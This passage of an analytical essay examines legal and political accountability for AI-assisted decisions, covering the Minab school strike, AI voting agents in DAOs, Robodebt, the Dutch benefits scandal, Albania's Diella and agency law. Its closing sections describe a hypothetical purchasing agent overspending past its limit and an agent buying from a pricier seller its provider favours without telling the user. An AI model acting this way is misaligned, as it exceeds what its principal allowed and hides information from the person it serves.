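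The usual defence of these exceptions is that lawsuits against suppliers would lead courts to second-guess decisions in war, and that suppliers would pass on the cost to the government anyway. This makes sense for a missile that does exactly what the army ordered, but is less convincing for an AI system whose supplier may be the only party that knows how it fails. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the experts' report in Geneva assigns no responsibility to technology companies. Governments could respond by putting warranties in their contracts that require a company to reimburse the state if it hides a known defect. This could give suppliers a reason to be honest, though it wouldn't give victims a right to sue.

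A company's employees could in principle be guilty of assisting a war crime. But the Rome Statute requires them to have helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and an engineer who writes targeting software years before a war rarely has that purpose.

### Paying without finding a culprit

In 2016, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued instead for "war torts", under which a state would be liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Her model was the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways injured people without anyone meaning to, and courts developed modern tort law in response. In 2022, she extended the proposal to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

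The extension would matter to the salt worker's family. His death might not have been a violation, so the 2016 proposal could leave them with nothing. Under the 2022 proposal, they would only need to show that the drone killed him.

One objection to a war-torts treaty is that states are already responsible for violations without criminal fault. This is a fair criticism of the 2016 version, although a treaty could still add a claims body that people can use. Another objection is that rich states might treat compensation for civilian deaths as an operating cost and face less pressure to prosecute. Compensation does not have to replace prosecution, but a government might well offer money in the hope of avoiding a trial. Liability could also tempt an enemy to put civilians near targets, or an army to hide the deaths it causes. A claims body could reduce an award when the other side had deliberately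 exposed its own civilians, but it would struggle to deal with hidden deaths.

The practical objection is harder to answer, because states that would not accept a mandate in Geneva to negotiate binding limits on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept open-ended liability for them. A voluntary fund with fixed payments seems more achievable and would at least spare families from having to prove what happened inside a secret headquarters.

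### Who could face a court over Minab?

The strike on the school in Minab seems to have broken the duty to verify, because US forces relied on a record about ten years out of date. Orenstein reached this conclusion in March 2026 and counted the failure as a violation separate from the attack on a civilian building. The legal site Lawfare points out that US forces have often studied patterns of civilian life before attacks and prepared "no-strike" lists of protected places, so such precautions were familiar to them. In November, Just Security published a further two-part analysis by Amann and Dannenbaum (2026). *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* covers whether the strike violated the law of war, and *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* covers US accountability.

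It is much less clear whether anyone committed a war crime. Orenstein thought no one had under the Rome Statute, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Bo thought the failures were so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be difficult to deny either intent or conscious acceptance of the risk. Her inference to intent seems too strong, because the playground being visible from space doesn't show that planners saw it.

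Recklessness has become more plausible since March, because CNN's sources have said that senior commanders bypassed warnings about badly outdated intelligence. If that is true, those commanders resemble the second officer in the table above, who knew that the file was old and didn't check. A prosecutor would still need to show how specific the warnings were. A warning that a building may now be a school is stronger evidence than a warning that its record is from 2013, and a general warning about thousands of records is weaker evidence than either.

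The UN's fact-finding mission based its accusation on recklessness, and lawyers have criticised its reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) holds that US forces undoubtedly committed war crimes in Iran but finds the mission's analysis unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The mission is not a court and can't convict anyone.

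Orenstein also asks about the interval between missiles. He describes three hits, though other accounts give two. After the first, the school's principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the next missile hit that room. If someone saw the result of the first hit and let the attack continue, the case against them would be far more serious. If the missiles were programmed together, investigators would have to ask whether anyone could have stopped the later ones.

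| Possible defendant | What someone would have to prove | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer who approved the target | Knowledge that it was civilian or, on the broader view, conscious and unjustified risk-taking | US court-martial or federal court; possibly a foreign court or the ICC |
| Analyst or planner | A known duty to check or update the record, and neglect of it | US court-martial |
| Senior commander | Her own knowledge or recklessness, or a crime by subordinates that she should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | The same courts as for the approving officer |
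| United States | Failure to take feasible precautions, or an attack on a civilian object without a reasonable belief that it was military | No court with obvious jurisdiction; Iran could negotiate a settlement |
| Palantir | A defect or failure to warn that contributed to the deaths | US civil court, subject to the military exceptions |

Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but that would expose its own officials to investigation, and the same UN report accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity. The Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral. Courts in some other countries can try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, but they would need evidence and, in practice, a suspect who travels there. Prosecution under the US federal war crimes statute would also be difficult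 because, as Orenstein explains, the statute excludes collateral damage and deaths from lawful attacks. It also lets the secretaries of defence and state advise on any prosecution.

A court-martial for dereliction therefore looks like the most realistic criminal case. The charge applies only to service members, so a civilian official who cut the civilian-harm teams could not face it. If five people each assumed another had checked the file, it may be hard to prove which of them neglected a duty. Orenstein himself sees signs of a systemic failure rather than an individual one.

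Maven's role would not transfer any of this responsibility to the software, but prosecutors would have to ask what its users believed it did. An analyst who reasonably believed that Maven flagged old records has a better defence than one who knew that it did not, and she might point to whoever told her that it did. Orenstein worries that a system like Maven can lend an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

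### What has followed

The United States has a legal duty to investigate, which Orenstein traces to customary law and to the Pentagon's own rules, which require an inquiry after any credible allegation. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, cautions that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the immediate legal clarity it wants after civilians die. That is a good reason to wait a few months for a verdict, but a weaker reason to withhold a nearly finished report.

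According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the Pentagon's report on the school strike to be released before the midterm elections on 3 November. Six Democratic senators had asked for an explanation in March, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported further demands in July. In September, Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentions the school. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

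The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any court-martial, disciplinary action or payment to the families. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for prosecutions where there is enough evidence, and for full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation.

An earlier case gives some idea of what might happen. In October 2015, a US aircraft destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Within seven months, the military had published a redacted report and disciplined 16 people administratively. It brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had known the building was a hospital. It offered $6,000 to the family of each person killed. The Pentagon has already spent more than nine months on Minab.

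Secrecy affects each kind of claim differently. A foreign prosecutor can't show what a commander knew without access to the warnings the commander received. Iran can use public satellite images to argue that US forces failed to verify the target, so its claim against the United States depends less on classified files. Families suing Palantir would need the contract and the software's records, which the government could try to keep out of court as state secrets.

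Bo adds that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how an opaque AI system reached its recommendation, and suggests keeping decision logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Such logs would help only if someone independent could read them. A court-martial can examine classified evidence in closed session, but the US military decides whether to hold one.

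## Can an AI agent vote or govern for absent citizens and officials?

Voters can hold a representative to account far more easily than a court can convict a commander, because they can dismiss her without proving a crime. But to judge her fairly, they need to know what her job was. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who follows the instructions of the people she represents, from a trustee, who uses her own judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work. He withdrew from the next election when he saw that he would lose.

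Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought neither role was enough. Someone who only relays instructions is hardly acting at all, and someone who ignores people's wishes treats them as a guardian treats a child. She thought a representative should act in people's interests, stay responsive to them, and give them a good explanation whenever she goes against their wishes. The people represented must also be capable of acting and judging for themselves.

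Designers can build an AI agent to act as a delegate or a trustee. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes agents on the UOMI Network, a blockchain system, that cast token holders' votes by preset rules. These agents are delegates in the strict sense. An agent told to vote on an association's budget in whatever way is best for the association would be a trustee. But many AI voters try to predict how a person would have voted and then cast that vote. This is easy to confuse with following instructions, although the person may never have thought about the question. If the prediction is wrong, the agent has neither followed her instructions nor exercised judgement on her behalf.

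### An AI voter at work

Online organisations have gone furthest in letting software vote for people. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members can use digital tokens to vote on shared money and shared software, usually with one vote per token, but few do. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a comparison of several voting systems, which found that participation was low in all of them and that power was most concentrated where votes depend on tokens.

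In September 2024, the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a blockchain network, lent the voting power of 7 million of its ARB tokens to the project Event Horizon for a year. Anyone with a free pass could help decide how to cast these votes, so people with few tokens would have a reason to take part. The project issued 610 passes but reported that only about 18 people voted on a typical proposal. It concluded that following the debates was too much work for voters, so it gave each of them an AI agent.

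Event Horizon's *The mission* describes an agent that votes for a user after she answers a few questions about her preferences, which takes less than two minutes. The agent reads each proposal and the forum discussion about it, votes, and records its reasons. The user is on the loop because she can preview the vote, order a different one, or chat with the agent to change its later behaviour. A separate group that held the tokens could also veto the pool's vote.

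The number of voters rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks, but turnout is weak evidence of continued interest because each agent keeps voting until its owner tells it otherwise. Event Horizon takes continued use as a sign that people are satisfied, but this also counts people who have forgotten their agents. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that people who trust an agent too much may not notice that circumstances have changed, and so never update their preferences. Outsiders may also learn how to manipulate the agents.

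Someone had manipulated the pool with fake accounts shortly before the switch. Event Horizon responded by tracking internet addresses, reading users' chats with their agents, and freezing groups of agents that looked suspicious. These measures make fraud harder, but they also let the operator see how everyone votes and why, which public elections protect voters from.

### Who approved the change?

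The DAO had lent its tokens to encourage people to vote, and nobody had asked it whether agents could do the voting. L2BEAT, a research group that votes in the DAO, liked the idea of agents but thought they should have the DAO's approval. In May 2025, its *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* offered members three choices: accept agent voting, accept it but cut the pool to 100,000 tokens, or end the experiment.

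During the debate on L2BEAT's proposal, one group of delegates asked who controlled the pool's 187 active agents, noting that barely 18 people had voted in December. Another delegate complained that L2BEAT should not have had to hold the operator to account. The option to cut the pool to 100,000 tokens won the vote, and the group holding the tokens began returning the other 6.9 million, according to an update on the proposal. Unlike the commander of a drone without a communications link, the principal could take back most of its mandate, but it did so only because one attentive member raised the matter.

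One delegate opposed the cut for a different reason. The DAO was struggling to reach its quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote, and losing 7 million active votes would make this harder. A quorum is supposed to show that enough members care about a decision. Agents that vote on everything can meet it while hardly any members are paying attention.

Event Horizon had also offered to make the pool abstain from any contentious vote that the pool's votes would decide. This would have protected the DAO from a faulty or captured pool, but the members' votes would have counted only when they did not change the outcome.

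Other organisations plan to go further. The NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* scheduled a voting agent for early 2026. An earlier draft would have let people give their agents more freedom on some issues than on others, which is a sensible way to write a mandate. *QOC DAO* (2025) describes a design that removes people in its final stage, when agents that simulate groups of stakeholders score each proposal and their combined score is the decision. *Toward Web 4.0* recommends capping the share of votes that AI agents control, but notes that no DAO enforces such a cap.

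### Can a model predict how someone would vote?

Event Horizon's main argument is that 10,000 agents that match their owners' preferences 90% of the time are better than 10 people voting by hand. In experiments, models have been less than 90% accurate.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), by Gudiño and colleagues, used data from volunteers in Brazil who had compared random pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, the main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Gudiño and colleagues trained six language models on some of the volunteers' choices and tested how well they predicted the rest. An early version of the study reported accuracy of 69% to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated participants more accurately than those of others.

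The models also did better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. This suggests that they picked up individual differences that party labels miss. The study, now the first chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), also found that adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone. Estimating a group's preferences is a more modest use of AI than casting anyone's vote, and the evidence for it is stronger.

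*LLM Voting* (Yang et al., 2024) compared the budget votes of GPT-4 and Llama 2 with those of 180 people who had chosen among 24 projects for the city of Zurich. The models' choices changed with the ballot format and the order of the list. Describing a particular person for the model to imitate reduced some of these biases, but the models' votes could still be less varied than people's. If an association used such models to vote for its members, the result might not reflect members' unusual preferences. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the order of a list.

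A language model predicts a person's answers better when it has more information about them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which correctly predicted about 69% of their answers to a standard social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only about 81% of their own answers. The model's accuracy also differed less between political and racial groups when it had the interviews than when it had only demographic details. A two-minute questionnaire probably captures much less, and 90% accuracy may be impossible on questions that people have not made up their minds about.

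A high score can also mean very little when most voters agree. *DAO-AI* (2025) finds that an AI voter's decisions closely match the results of past DAO votes, but many of those votes were lopsided. On one software upgrade, Event Horizon reported 160 votes in favour and 1 against, so an agent that approved everything would have matched over 99% of those votes. The useful test is whether agents correctly predict the votes of people who disagree with the majority.

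### How 90% accuracy can lose a vote

Suppose the association's 10,000 members each have an AI agent that votes for them on whether to keep the youth programme. If everyone voted in person, 5,200 would vote to keep it and 4,800 to cut it. The agents are 90% accurate, so 1,000 of them vote against their owners' wishes.

| Whose agents make the 1,000 errors? | Votes to keep | Votes to cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
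| 500 supporters' and 500 opponents' | 5,200 | 4,800 |
| 700 supporters' and 300 opponents' | 4,800 | 5,200 |
| 1,000 supporters' | 4,200 | 5,800 |

Errors cancel out only if they affect both sides about equally. Here the programme loses if more than 600 of the errors affect its supporters. At 600, the agents are about 88.5% accurate for supporters and 91.7% for opponents. Few people would notice a gap of three percentage points, and the agents would still have the 90% average accuracy that the association paid for.

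Gaps like this are likely because members who want the same thing often share other traits. If the programme's supporters tend to have less education, and the agents predict such people less accurately, as the models did in Brazil, the errors will be biased against the programme. Adding more members doesn't help, because the bias grows with the membership.

Event Horizon is right that ten voters are a poor alternative. Ten randomly chosen members would produce a majority for keeping the programme only about 43% of the time, and would tie in about a quarter of cases. But the association could instead ask 1,000 randomly chosen members, who would reach the right result about nine times in ten, with no systematic bias. It could also use agents for lopsided votes and call on members whenever the agents' errors could account for the predicted margin.

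### Robodebt

Governments have much longer experience of letting software act in the name of officials who never see the case. Two of the worst examples come from Australia, whose system applied a fixed formula, and the Netherlands, whose system combined a risk-scoring model with human investigators. Neither involved modern AI agents, but both show how officials can lose track of decisions they remain responsible for.

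Australia bases unemployment and some other benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt divided people's yearly income from tax records by 26, as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight. If the result did not match what someone had declared, the system asked them to explain the difference. If they didn't, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, it could use the average to calculate a debt.

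A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Her income would average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. Under a simplified rule that reduces benefits by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the system would find an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and demand A$5,850, though she owed nothing. The scheme failed the tracking condition of meaningful human control because it treated people with the same yearly income alike, whether they had worked all year or half of it.

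Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, while Robodebt at its height sent up to 20,000 letters a week. The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. The government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based only on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action on terms that included A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

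The formula did exactly what officials had designed it to do, so nobody can blame the scheme on an unpredictable machine. The royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without a change in the law. The proposal that reached the cabinet nevertheless stated that no change was needed. Ministers therefore approved the scheme without knowing of a warning that might have stopped it, and the officials who knew of it did not deal with the people receiving the letters.

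### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority did have people examining childcare benefit cases. Parents receive these benefits in advance and must repay them if they were not entitled to them. For years, the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own contribution might have to return the full amount. Many families lost their savings, and some lost their homes.

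From 2013, a model that learned from past cases gave applications a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of higher risk, and officials were not told why it had flagged a family. An official who knows only that a file is suspicious may well read an ordinary missing receipt as evidence of fraud.

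Better software would not have prevented the scandal, though. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but people chose the all-or-nothing rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the government, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

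The Dutch case shows that putting an official back in the process, the remedy people might draw from Robodebt, isn't enough if she applies a cruel rule to people a machine has chosen for reasons she can't see. Many of the people responsible were also absent, though not because of software. Legislators had passed a strict law without following what it did to families.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and make public contracts "100% incorruptible". Diella had started in January as a chatbot that helps people use government services online. The state's information agency, AKSHI, built it with Microsoft on a version of OpenAI's GPT model.

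Diella has no legal authority to make decisions. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, and that the decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella as a member but made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the system was not really part of the government.

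The plans for Diella were also more modest than the title of minister suggests. Pillay (2025) reported in *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government* that Diella would draft contract terms, propose who may bid, set a maximum price and check bidders' documents. A human procurement expert would sign off each step. This makes Diella a decision-support system, and its value would depend on whether the experts checked its work before signing off.

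More than a year later, the government has yet to build the system that would give Diella this work. In a speech reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that Albania was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers in that system, so companies would no longer have to collect documents. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions, but 24 Orë's *Rama* reports that the prime minister is aiming for procurement entirely through AI. The timetable is also unclear. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) announced a start within the autumn, but another government notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, says the economy minister is aiming for the autumn of the following year.

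Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI itself. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), they accuse senior officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They have charged the director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone by August. The tenders in question do not include Diella's development. Rama had argued that Diella could not be corrupt because it has no cousins, and ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on the anniversary. The people who write Diella's instructions and choose its data do have relatives they might favour, so an honest procurement system still needs someone to watch them.

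### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that contain suitable safeguards. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the decision.

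In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human approver. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender could not give one and SCHUFA would not have to.

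The same reasoning could cover a benefits official who nearly always follows a model. The court did not say how often she would have to disagree with it for the decision to count as her own. Article 22 protects the people a decision is about, so it would probably do little for association members whose agent votes the wrong way on a budget.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Reviewers in experiments often lacked these abilities, and a legal requirement alone can't ensure that overseers have them.

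None of this applies yet. The EU postponed it with a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who gets public benefits. For high-risk AI inside products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly so that technical standards would be ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

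The Act would have treated the two benefits systems differently if both had been in the EU. The Dutch model would probably count as high-risk because it learned from data and helped decide who kept a public benefit. Robodebt's averaging needed oversight at least as badly, but it might fall outside the Act because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Procurement is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Diella's planned work would not clearly count as high-risk even if Albania were in the EU.

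### Which decisions should people keep?

The strongest argument for delegation is that it could widen participation. Most people will never read forty pages about a software upgrade or a parish budget, and an agent that roughly represents them may be fairer than leaving every decision to the few who take part. Agents are also fast. Event Horizon expects to complete a vote in minutes, although speed is worth little if it leaves members no time to discuss the question. Consistency is an advantage when a rule is good, since two claimants with the same facts should get the same answer, but Robodebt consistently applied the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people.

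Opponents doubt that a result is legitimate if nobody took part in making it. People often accept losing a vote because they had a fair chance to persuade others. If agents predict everyone's vote from last year's preferences, there is nobody to persuade. Supporters can reply that many human voters don't listen either, and that Event Horizon's agents at least read the debate. But reading the debate helps only if an argument can change an agent's vote as it would have changed its owner's, which is much harder to test than whether the agent matches the owner's old opinions.

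Explaining decisions raises a similar difficulty. An official who refuses a benefit owes the claimant an explanation that she can check and challenge. An agent can produce a fluent explanation for every vote, but that explanation may not describe what determined the vote. It is safer for a public authority to make the agent apply published criteria and show which facts it relied on, so that people can find errors in its explanation.

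Some powers perhaps cannot be delegated at all. Germany allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a law permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion. Australian social security law, by contrast, lets the head of the department arrange for a computer program to make decisions and treats those decisions as the head's own. This makes clear whose decisions they are, but it doesn't ensure that the head knows anything about them.

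Requiring that a human mind make each official decision can also hurt the people the requirement is meant to protect. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to let him settle his debt for a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office later demanded more interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so the office could disown it. A fairer rule would let authorities reserve discretionary decisions for people but make those authorities honor whatever their software tells the public.

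The association's clearest candidate for a reserved power is any vote on the delegate itself. When Arbitrum's members debated the pool's future, the pool's own agents voted too, and 189 of 218 chose to cut it to 100,000 tokens. They happened to vote for less power, after their operator had publicly supported the proposal. Members who want to be sure they can revoke a mandate should cast that vote themselves.

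## Whose act is it in civil law when an AI agent makes a deal or a mistake?

An association can revoke its agent's mandate and still owe money for what the agent has already bought. Suppose the treasurer tells an AI purchasing agent to buy 40 tents for the youth programme for no more than €10,000. Prices have risen, and the agent orders the tents from an online shop at €375 each, or €15,000 in total. The shop did not know about the limit. Civil law has to determine who bears the extra cost.

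### If the buyer were human

The law of agency applies to relationships that both sides have agreed to. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, the agent consents to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Other legal systems often reach similar results with different rules.

If the association had sent a human buyer, Marta, she would have had actual authority to do what the treasurer told her and whatever else she reasonably understood the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who must send a document overnight for up to $100. If the post has been unreliable, he may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service without asking. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

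Marta had no actual authority to spend €15,000, but the shop could still hold the association to the order if she had apparent authority. She had it if the association had led the shop to reasonably believe she could place the order, for example by giving her the title of purchasing manager or by paying for similar orders before. In that case, the association's private limit doesn't protect it, since it could have told the shop about the limit.

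The association could also ratify the purchase by accepting it afterwards, knowing the important facts. It would have to accept the whole deal, so it couldn't keep 40 tents and pay only €10,000. Without authority or ratification, the association would owe nothing, but the shop could sue Marta, because people who act as agents implicitly guarantee they have authority.

Marta would also owe the association a duty of loyalty. If she found the tents for €9,000, she could not charge the association €10,000 and keep the difference. Because of this duty, the treasurer does not need to list every kind of self-dealing in advance.

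### What fits software, and what doesn't

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which site to use, what to sell or how to market it. Agency law has long required agents to interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. Developers can design software to do the same.

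But software can't consent to a relationship, and the Restatement allows only people and other entities with legal capacity to be agents. An AI agent also owns nothing, so nobody can recover €5,000 from it. Even if it had money to lose, Kolt argues, financial incentives would often address the wrong problem, because human agents tend to fail their principals through disloyalty and AI agents through incompetence.

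Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, therefore regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", not as the legal agent of either. Mik (2026) welcomes this conclusion in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's forthcoming article.

The owner can be worse off if the law treats the software as a tool rather than as a legal agent. If the software were an agent, the association could argue that it had exceeded its authority, and the shop would have to show apparent authority. If the software is a tool, the association itself has sent an order for €15,000, much as if the treasurer had typed the wrong number.

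DeMott suggests that courts could still borrow the idea of apparent authority to protect outsiders. Mik replies that courts don't need it if the user of a tool is responsible anyway. Mik adds that it often won't fit, because a customer who deals with a shop's bot sees one company rather than a company and its representative. This seems right for a shop's bot, but a purchasing agent that announces whom it is buying for does look like a representative.

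Full agency status would also be awkward because the law often treats principals as knowing what their agents know. If the purchasing agent had processed a review reporting that the tents leak, the association might lose its right to complain about the leaks. Mik warns that this rule was made for human knowledge and that "knowledge" in a neural network is hard to extract.

Loyalty is a problem because the company behind an AI agent can profit from the agent's choices, even though the software itself cannot. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. It buys the item at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai note that the specification OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 ranked the platform's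 and developer's instructions above the user's.

They propose training agents to be loyal to users and to disclose whom they represent. In a later article, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software design can address several of agency law's concerns, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent. This is convincing for spending limits, since a system that rejects payments above €10,000 is more useful than a right to sue afterwards. It is less convincing for loyalty, because the company that designs the controls may profit from disloyalty.

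### Who pays for the tents?

| | Agency law | Contract law | Product liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop | The association paid for the agent's earlier orders, so the agent seemed to have authority | The association used software to send an order, and its private limit is irrelevant | No useful claim, since the shop has suffered no injury or damage to property |
| Association | The agent had no authority above €10,000 | The shop should have noticed the mistake; the developer promised that the limit would hold | The software was defective |
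| Developer | It was not the buyer or the buyer's representative | Its terms of service limit what it owes, and the treasurer did not switch on the spending cap | The association has lost only money |

The shop probably has the best case. Under contract law, the outcome generally depends on what a reasonable person in the shop's position would have understood, and an order for 40 tents at the market price is ordinary.

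The Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide by UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade-law commission, points the same way. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. An optional article prevents the other party from relying on the action if two conditions hold:

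- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The shop had no reason to suspect anything, so the association fails the second condition. It might have succeeded if the agent had ordered 4,000 tents, or had mentioned its €10,000 budget while negotiating. The first condition may also become harder to meet as more agents are known to exceed their instructions. The Model Law, which the UN General Assembly recommended in December 2024, has force only in states that choose to enact it.

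Singapore's highest court considered a more extreme mistake in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs exchanged two cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's operator reversed the trades, but the court upheld them. Because the software had only followed its code, the judges asked what its programmer had known, and found that he had not known other traders would be making a mistake. That approach would be hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because no programmer has the particular sale in mind.

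If the association has to pay the shop, its claim against the developer depends mainly on the contract between them. A promise that the agent would never exceed its limit would help the association, but business software terms often cap the developer's liability. The claim may also be smaller than €5,000, since the association now owns tents worth €15,000 and could resell some.

A private buyer in the EU would often have an easier remedy, because consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. An association doesn't count as a consumer. Riedl and Desai also point to chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment, but a bank may refuse if the treasurer gave the agent the card details.

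Businesses can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance whose acts count. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

### What courts and legislatures have decided

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot indicated that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but the policy on a page it linked to did not allow requests after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

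The tribunal called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. But the case concerned information given carelessly, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether software that exceeds its instructions can bind a company to a contract.

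A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court let a claim proceed that a company supplying AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, which can be sued, not its software. None of these cases involved an AI agent that exceeded its owner's spending limit.

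California has gone further by statute. AB 316, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It removes that defense but doesn't create liability, so the victim still has to prove a case.

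Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer who can't argue that the AI acted by itself might therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) offers a good reply, which is that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens, and published incidents have already shown that agents exceed their instructions.

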